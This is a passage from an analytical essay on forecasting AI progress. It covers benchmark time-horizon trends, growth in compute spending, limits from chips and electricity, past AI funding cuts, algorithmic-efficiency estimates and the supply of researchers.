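Extending the line three years, to October 2028, gives a capability of about 4.4. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 calendar weeks but 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

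The range is also too narrow. After three years, the lowest and highest growth rates lead to capabilities 0.66 units apart, which their formula converts into an elevenfold difference in the horizon. The stated range is about that wide, so it seems to cover little besides uncertainty about the past rate. It leaves out the chance that the rate will change and the error in converting capabilities to horizons.

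The single scale doesn't capture that some models are better at programming and worse at tasks with images than their overall capability suggests. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Still, the scale predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

### Whether hindcasts could have caught the faster trend

Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast from September 2024, just before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The old trend only slightly underestimated the following year, even though they had deliberately chosen the worst starting date. But when they used a computer to find the point where the trend changed, the result was April 2024, with growth nearly doubling from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. An error of that size is small after one year, but after five it would be 1.7 units, or a factor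 of about 500 in the task time horizon.

METR's data allow a similar check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the best models would reach eight hours by November 2026; if it doubled every four months, they would reach 38 hours. The actual figure was about 40 hours. METR had noticed in March 2025 that progress since 2024 might be faster than the longer-term trend, but the difference was hard to distinguish from noise.

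Choosing the newest and fastest trend doesn't always work, though. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 would have given these forecasts for a year later:

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

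The middle one came closest to the 40-hour result, but in January nobody had good reason to expect that. These checks are rough because the latest figure comes from a new set of tasks. Cotra's own median forecast in January for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she expected over 100, which may be too high.

Arguments for expecting a change in the growth rate also left its size and duration uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's explanation that companies had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. METR thought this would probably keep growth faster, but said it could also be a one-time boost. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August,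 but GPT-5's horizon was less than half that long.

Forecasters may at least be able to notice a change soon after it starts. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change.

The rate may now have changed again. METR studied Anthropic's internal research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

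### How benchmark trends compare with real work

A correct forecast of benchmark performance may not describe what AI can do at work. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that need judgment, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

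*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons Naam estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He got the benchmark figures by converting a version of Ho and colleagues' scale into METR horizons, so errors in that conversion may account for part of the gap.

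If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap means a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will grow, and dates for real work extrapolated from benchmarks will be increasingly too early. Four months is a short period to base this conclusion on, though these data are some of the only direct evidence.

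### What can be extrapolated over decades

If tests stay useful for only a year or two, a forecast for 2046 depends on ten or more tests that don't exist yet. Researchers can put new tests on the same scale as old ones, as Ho and colleagues do, but nobody today would know what a capability score of 13 in 2046 meant. Task time horizons are easier to understand, but very long ones are also hard to interpret. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every four months for ten years, it would reach about 21 million working years, and nobody could time a person on a task that long.

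The short data record also limits forecasts. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, error in the estimated trend adds more to forecast error than future shocks do once the forecast extends further ahead than the data goes back. METR's full record covers about seven years, and the faster trend covers less than three. If AI progress behaves at all like those costs, the faster trend supports forecasts to about 2029.

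Statistical fits can't show when growth will level off. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Erdil prefers to start from what the human brain needs to learn a task. By his estimate, AI companies already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match it, but they lack an algorithm as good. He assumes that finding one could take anywhere from at most about 10³⁰ operations, the compute people have used so far, to 10⁴⁵, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance, and he halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He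 thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. This approach works for tasks on which AI still scores zero, but the 20% comes directly from spreading the probability evenly, an assumption that no benchmark can test.

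## Whether spending, chips and power can keep growing

Test scores and task time horizons have risen while companies put about five times more compute into their largest language models each year. Extending those trends to 2035 or 2046 also requires assumptions about the future supply of money, chips and electricity.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

A company can get more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates the current growth rates. Its comparison of company accounts covers the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

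| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 times |
| Cost of training it | 3.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 times |
| Capital spending of the five companies | 1.7 times |

These growth rates are consistent with each other. Multiplying the growth in training costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. Multiplying the growth in capital spending by the same factor gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, the growth in chip sales.

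Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, so the largest training runs take up a growing share of the world's AI chips. If the largest run used 2% of those chips today and its share doubled every year, it would need all of them in less than six years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the leading labs OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so even taking over everyone else's chips would increase their total only three- to fivefold.

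### Why spending has to slow down

Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and its cost grows 2.5-fold a year. In a world economy of $110 trillion, it reaches a share s of the economy after

ln(s × 110 trillion / 10 billion) / ln(2.5) years.

At that rate, spending that starts at $10 billion would reach 1% of the economy in about five years, 10% in under eight, and all of it in just over ten. Starting from $1 billion would delay each date by only two and a half years, and ordinary economic growth would add a few months.

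Real training runs are cheaper than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for a leading run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year from $500 million, it would reach 1% of the world economy in about six years, or early 2032.

Spending need not stop at exactly 1%. The United States spent nearly 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project over three years. Investment in computing infrastructure has already doubled to 1.4% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though that investment is spread across many projects. The exact limit matters little, because spending would reach a limit ten times higher less than three years later.

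If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, compute would multiply by 1.03 × 1.49 ≈ 1.53 each year, doubling about every 20 months instead of every five months. It would still grow 70-fold per decade, compared with ten-million-fold at the current rate.

### How earlier funding ended

Funders have cut AI budgets sharply before, even though they still had money. In Britain, Lighthill's 1973 report led the government to withdraw most of its support. In the United States, Congress told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, DARPA, had been the main funder of American AI. In 1974 it canceled a contract with Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year because it hadn't received the system it expected, which was supposed to obey a pilot's spoken commands.

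Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion over about ten years on computers that were supposed to reason with logic, hold conversations and translate. The researchers built working machines with many processors, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that few people wanted the new machines. The project also missed its most ambitious goals.

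The expert systems boom ended in the late 1980s. Many of the programs ran on expensive computers built specially for AI, and the market for these computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same software. Expert systems were also costly to keep up to date. DARPA cut its AI funding around the same time, under a new head of computing research who had a low opinion of expert systems.

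Forecasters could have predicted some of this. Congress changed the rules five years before DARPA canceled the Carnegie Mellon contract, and the Fifth Generation project had a planned end from the start. Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, about three years before it came. But they gave no date, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. A forecaster in 1984 could reasonably have expected a cut within ten years, but could not have said which year.

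A crude base rate gives a similar estimate today. Two big declines in about 70 years suggest a chance of roughly 1 in 35 each year, or 25% over a decade. But this estimate rests on only two cases, and the AI industry is now quite different from what it was in either.

The earlier cuts also did little to slow the growth of compute. OpenAI found in an addendum to its 2018 study, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, that training compute doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, from 1959 to 2012, through booms and busts. Most of that growth apparently came from hardware, which kept getting cheaper whatever happened to AI budgets. Higher spending now accounts for about three quarters of the growth, so a funding cut would slow it much more.

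### What changes when customers pay

In the 1970s a few officials could end most of a country's AI research. Today AI funding comes from customers, the profits of large companies, and investors, so no government committee could cancel it. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold, to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

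Revenue doesn't rule out a bust, though. Companies paid for expert systems too, until they found they could do without them or buy the hardware more cheaply. And AI companies order chips and data centers years before they know what customers will pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if revenue disappoints, which would slow the fivefold growth in training compute.

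Revenue makes a cut in spending somewhat easier to foresee. Forecasters in 1973 had to guess what a committee would conclude, but today they can follow sales, debt and orders every quarter. These figures may give a year or two of warning, which is little help for a forecast about 2040.

### How earlier forecasts of compute turned out

OpenAI's 2018 study "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. The company thought this growth might continue for several more years but said it was very uncertain. Its co-founder Greg Brockman was more confident and told a committee of Congress that he expected five more years of this growth using existing hardware technology.

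Carey (2018) doubted this within weeks, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He estimated that the largest experiment, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, and that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a private company's largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much better specialized chips might extend that to ten.

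Brockman was wrong. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly one-eightieth of what the trend implied for March 2023. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before anyone reached his spending limits. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, less than his estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

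Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend from January 2022. By October 2022, a model on the trend would cost more than the US government's $3.5 billion laser fusion facility, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, one model would also need every AI chip in every data center for three years.

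They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. They also guessed that a GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the actual GPT-4.

Lohn and Musser's advice has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on ever more compute, and recommended that governments invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing. But training compute kept growing fivefold a year, or more than 3,000-fold in five years. They had shown that tenfold growth couldn't continue, but that was little help in predicting how fast compute would grow afterwards.

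### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked instead how large a training run could be by 2030, given several physical limits.

| Limit | Largest possible training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

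It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power would be the first limit on the size of a run, followed by chips.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, calculating with shorter numbers to double that efficiency, and training to take three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centers combined used about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

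So far the industry is on course to meet the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt, and the power capacity of the largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a single site will reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. The forecast is hard to score, however, because it concerns what companies could build. If investors lose interest in 2028 and nobody attempts such a training run, Epoch AI could still have been right that it was feasible.

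A year later, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would soon slow for another reason, the increasing lead time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one project earns before paying for a much larger one, so growth slows as projects take longer. Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035.

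The slowdown isn't visible at the leading labs yet. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument. Epoch AI's latest estimates are threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Meta's Hyperion data center, which the 2025 article expected in late 2029 or 2030, should have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. Across the industry, growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

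### The money in late 2026

Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, about double what it was a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of the revenue came from data centers, and profit was $65.3 billion.

The largest cloud and internet companies raised their capital spending from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030. If the analysts are right, the computing power these companies buy each year will soon grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year.

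But analysts have been bad at predicting AI capital spending even a few months ahead. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Their forecast of flat spending from 2028 to 2030 may reflect caution more than knowledge of the companies' plans.

There are better reasons to expect slower growth. Capital spending at the five big companies has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its lifetime, but any spending beyond their operating cash has to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. FactSet (2026) reports that all five are turning to outside finance.

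Lenders have so far been willing to fund the growth in AI spending. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The chip designer Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without protection, and who get repaid last, receive 8.5%.

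Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. However, Broadcom and Google, which supports the data center loans in a similar way, both profit from selling the equipment, so if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales at the same time as they had to cover Anthropic's missed payments. The arrangement makes growth easier while demand rises but could make a downturn worse.

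### What the electricity projections imply

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026), up from about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). The agency expects delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging factories. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned data centers that would need far more power than the grids can supply, and they won't build all of them.

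A single training run of the size Epoch AI described would fit easily within the projected total. Drawing 6 gigawatts for a year uses 53 terawatt-hours, about 5% of that total.

The projection leaves much less room for the industry as a whole to grow. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or an average of 44 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts AI's current use in the tens of gigawatts. If it is 20, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for four years while chips become 28% more efficient each year, the rate from 2010 to 2024, AI would need about 290 gigawatts in 2030. The agency's figures allow at most 64, the current 20 plus the increase of 44, which is enough for computing power to grow about 1.7-fold a year.

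This is a rough calculation, and newer chips may save more energy than the old trend suggests. The agency's projection is also based on governments' stated policies, which could change. But if the calculation is even roughly right, the growth of AI computing will slow considerably before 2030, even if a few companies can still build enormous sites.

### The argument for AGI by 2030 or much later

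Some forecasters conclude that AGI will probably come either by about 2030 or much later. They argue that AI has improved mainly because companies keep using more compute and more researchers, and that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. If AI isn't good enough by then to pay for further growth or speed up its own development, they expect progress to slow and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year to fall.

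A simple model shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that AGI needs between zero and 15 more tenfold increases in compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. The range is as wide as the one Erdil used. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.7 of a tenfold increase each year, which gives a 4.7% yearly chance of AGI. At 1.53-fold growth, the yearly chance falls to 1.2%. If growth slows at the end of 2030, the chance of AGI is about 19% in the four years before the slowdown and 12% in the ten years after it.

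That leaves a 69% chance of arrival after 2040. So the argument gives a reason to expect a lower chance of arrival in the 2030s than a smooth forecast gives, but it doesn't show that AGI by 2030 is likely. The chance of early arrival depends on the assumed range, and someone who thinks AGI needs at most three more tenfold increases would get a very different answer.

### Whether slower compute means slower progress

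Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested the link between compute and progress. In their model, the task time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute (from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold) would double the doubling time of the horizon.

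They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date when AI completes one-month tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay was seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If progress ran at half speed from 2028, something due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, but something due in 2038 would arrive in 2048.

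The direct evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, keeping the algorithms the same within each family. More compute brought steady gains over about four orders of magnitude, with some leveling off at the top. If the leveling off is real, the delays are longer, growing from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

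Events since then fit the model badly. It implies that time horizons can grow twice as fast only if compute also grows twice as fast. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about 3.6, yet Epoch AI still estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. Something besides compute must have contributed, probably including the new methods for training reasoning models. Another such advance could make up for slower growth in compute, though researchers may find fewer advances if they have less compute for experiments.

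If growth in compute slowed from fivefold to 1.53-fold a year and growth in horizons slowed in proportion, horizons would still double about every 14 months, compared with every 3.6 months before. By 2030 AI might already complete tasks that take a person years, and it would keep improving after that. Someone whose definition of AGI is only slightly beyond that point should therefore expect a delay of a few years, not decades.

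The date of the slowdown is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, projected that exponential growth would continue until 2030, but listed investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as plausible reasons for an earlier slowdown. Growth could also last longer if AI earns enough to justify spending several percent of the world economy on it. By the earlier arithmetic, however, even a tenfold higher limit would delay the slowdown by less than three years at recent growth rates, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

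The most serious objection is that AI might take over the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are limited mainly by compute, so even unlimited researchers wouldn't speed them up. When they let human researchers contribute as well, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation used OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems could do researchers' work, research labor could grow far faster than any company can hire, and a slowdown in chip purchases might matter much less.

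## Researchers, talent concentration and algorithmic progress

How good an AI model will be depends only partly on the amount of compute used to train it. Researchers also find better ways to train models, so a new model can match an older one with much less compute. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since some starting year. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and researchers make training six times as efficient, effective compute grows 30-fold. A long-range forecast therefore depends on future discoveries, which are much harder to count than chips, as well as on what companies will buy.

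### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the scale on which they had combined 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

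exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, slightly more than half of the total growth of 0.55.

The true figure could easily be very different. Ho and colleagues' range is wide, from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The yearly gain is fourfold if k comes from Llama 2 and twentyfold if it comes from Llama 3.1, and each generation has only four models. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra compute helped those models less, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by better methods.

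Anson Ho, the study's first author, reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Most were between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, but their error ranges ran from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The public data mostly leave out post-training, the later stage in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks, because companies rarely reveal how much compute it takes.

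### Why the estimates measure different things

Matching an existing model is much easier than building the best one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least compute used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Companies that are catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Fast catch-up therefore doesn't show that the best models are improving equally fast.

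In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This cost falls when methods improve, but also when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. A forecaster who used the 13-fold figure for algorithmic progress and then added the effect of cheaper chips would count that effect twice.

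The gains also depend on the size of the model. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), researchers trained small models with older and newer methods. They found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of neural network, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended the trends to 10²³ operations, total progress came to 2.23-fold a year. Most of the gains came from the switch to Transformers and the discovery behind Chinchilla, that developers should train smaller models on more text.

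This extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the result is far from certain. If it is roughly right, algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. Some of the measured progress happened because companies used the same few inventions in ever larger models, and that progress would slow if the models stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect of scale dependence is small when companies measure progress every year or so. In his hypothetical example, a new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain from the new methods might be 2.5-fold. He asks AI companies to publish the real numbers, which would do more to settle the question than another analysis of public models.

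Better data may matter more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

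| What improves | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a given capability, leading models | 6 times | Ho and colleagues |
| Lowest training compute that matches an existing capability | 16 to 60 times | MIRI |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13 times | Epoch AI |
| Same price, without hardware and competition | 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training efficiency, extrapolated to 10²³ operations | 2.2 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
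| Training efficiency of small models, public methods and data | 1.9 times | Patel and Han |

The low figures at the bottom leave out most of post-training and whatever the leading labs keep secret, so they probably understate progress at the frontier. Patel and Han's result still raises a problem for long forecasts. People write less new text each year than the internet already holds, and developers can gain only so much by choosing better text from what exists. Further gains of this kind may depend on AI-written text, which Patel and Han didn't test.

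### What Kaplan's statement does to compute forecasts

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the models' training used.

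If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ three years later, at least 25 times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models used. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's very largest models may be exceptions that used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so rivals' models may have used more compute.

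Forecasts based on compute need some correction if outsiders overestimate how much compute models use. If they credit a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and it used 10²⁶, the missing factor of five must have come from better methods or data, and limits on chips and electricity matter less than they seem to. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 1.53-fold a year while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about a third more slowly on a logarithmic scale. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on experiments that also need compute, so the same slowdown eventually cuts that growth by about three quarters.

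Kaplan's statement doesn't show which of these is right. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. But his statement does mean that forecasters have measured the smaller part of recent progress fairly well and the larger part badly.

### How many researchers there are and where they work

AI companies publish little about how many researchers they have, but revenue figures give a rough idea of their total staff. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Both companies had revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, so each must have had only a few thousand employees, many of them in sales, law or administration. The number of people worldwide who develop the most advanced training methods is probably in the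 low thousands, though this is a guess.

Data by country are better but older. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. It found that 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Nearly half had taken their first degree in China. Conference papers are a poor guide to the leading companies, though, because those companies now publish much less of their best work.

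OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Counts of AI talent by city usually cover job advertisements or everyone with AI skills, so they don't show where the few thousand people working on frontier AI live.

Researchers also often move between the companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some of that imbalance is to be expected when a smaller company is hiring quickly.

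### Whether concentration makes progress steadier

A small, mobile group of researchers could make progress easier to predict. If one lab makes a mistake or loses its best people, the others carry on, and good ideas spread when people change jobs. The ten best models that Ho and colleagues compared differed by at most about 0.2 units of capability, or roughly four months of progress. Eight Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year, and all eight inventors later left Google.

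A much larger departure nearly happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. OpenAI might not have survived losing them, but they would have taken most of its knowledge to Microsoft, so the move would probably have delayed AI progress by months rather than years.

Labs that use the same methods can also make the same mistakes. After 2020 the leading labs followed a scaling law that led them to build models too large and train them on too little text. Nobody corrected this until Chinchilla in 2022, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts. The correction spread quickly because DeepMind published it. A lab that made a similar discovery today might well keep it secret. For example, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because it contained information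 that "could accelerate other AI developers."

Important methods may sometimes spread slowly, too. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. If both changes came from large-scale reasoning training, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of a method its main competitor was already using in models it sold to the public.

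All of this is anecdotal. Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI lab slows down after its best researchers leave, or how often the labs are all wrong about the same thing. Over one or two years, having several labs that copy each other probably does make progress steadier. For a 20-year forecast, their shared mistakes seem more worrying, because a forecaster can't average over independent attempts if every lab is trying the same thing.

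### Why a steady trend needs more and more researchers

A steady trend can depend on a large increase in effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that each Moore's law doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity, the yearly rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 7% a year. They found similar declines in farming and medicine, and across the American economy research productivity halved about every 13 years.

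This doesn't mean the extra researchers achieved little. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and over the same period the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the result. Davidson uses the same ratio for AI and calls it r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

An r of 1 means that researchers must double their total effort to double efficiency again. Estimates of r for AI are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI.

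Chip companies could keep their trend going for four decades because they needed only about 7% more research effort each year. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a staff of 3,000 would grow to 330,000 in ten years, which is hard to believe for a job that requires rare skills. Companies are also training fewer beginners. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with up to a year's experience make up 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in 2019, and its median expert expects that share to change little through 2040. Most of those hires aren't AI researchers, so this is weak evidence about the future supply of researchers.

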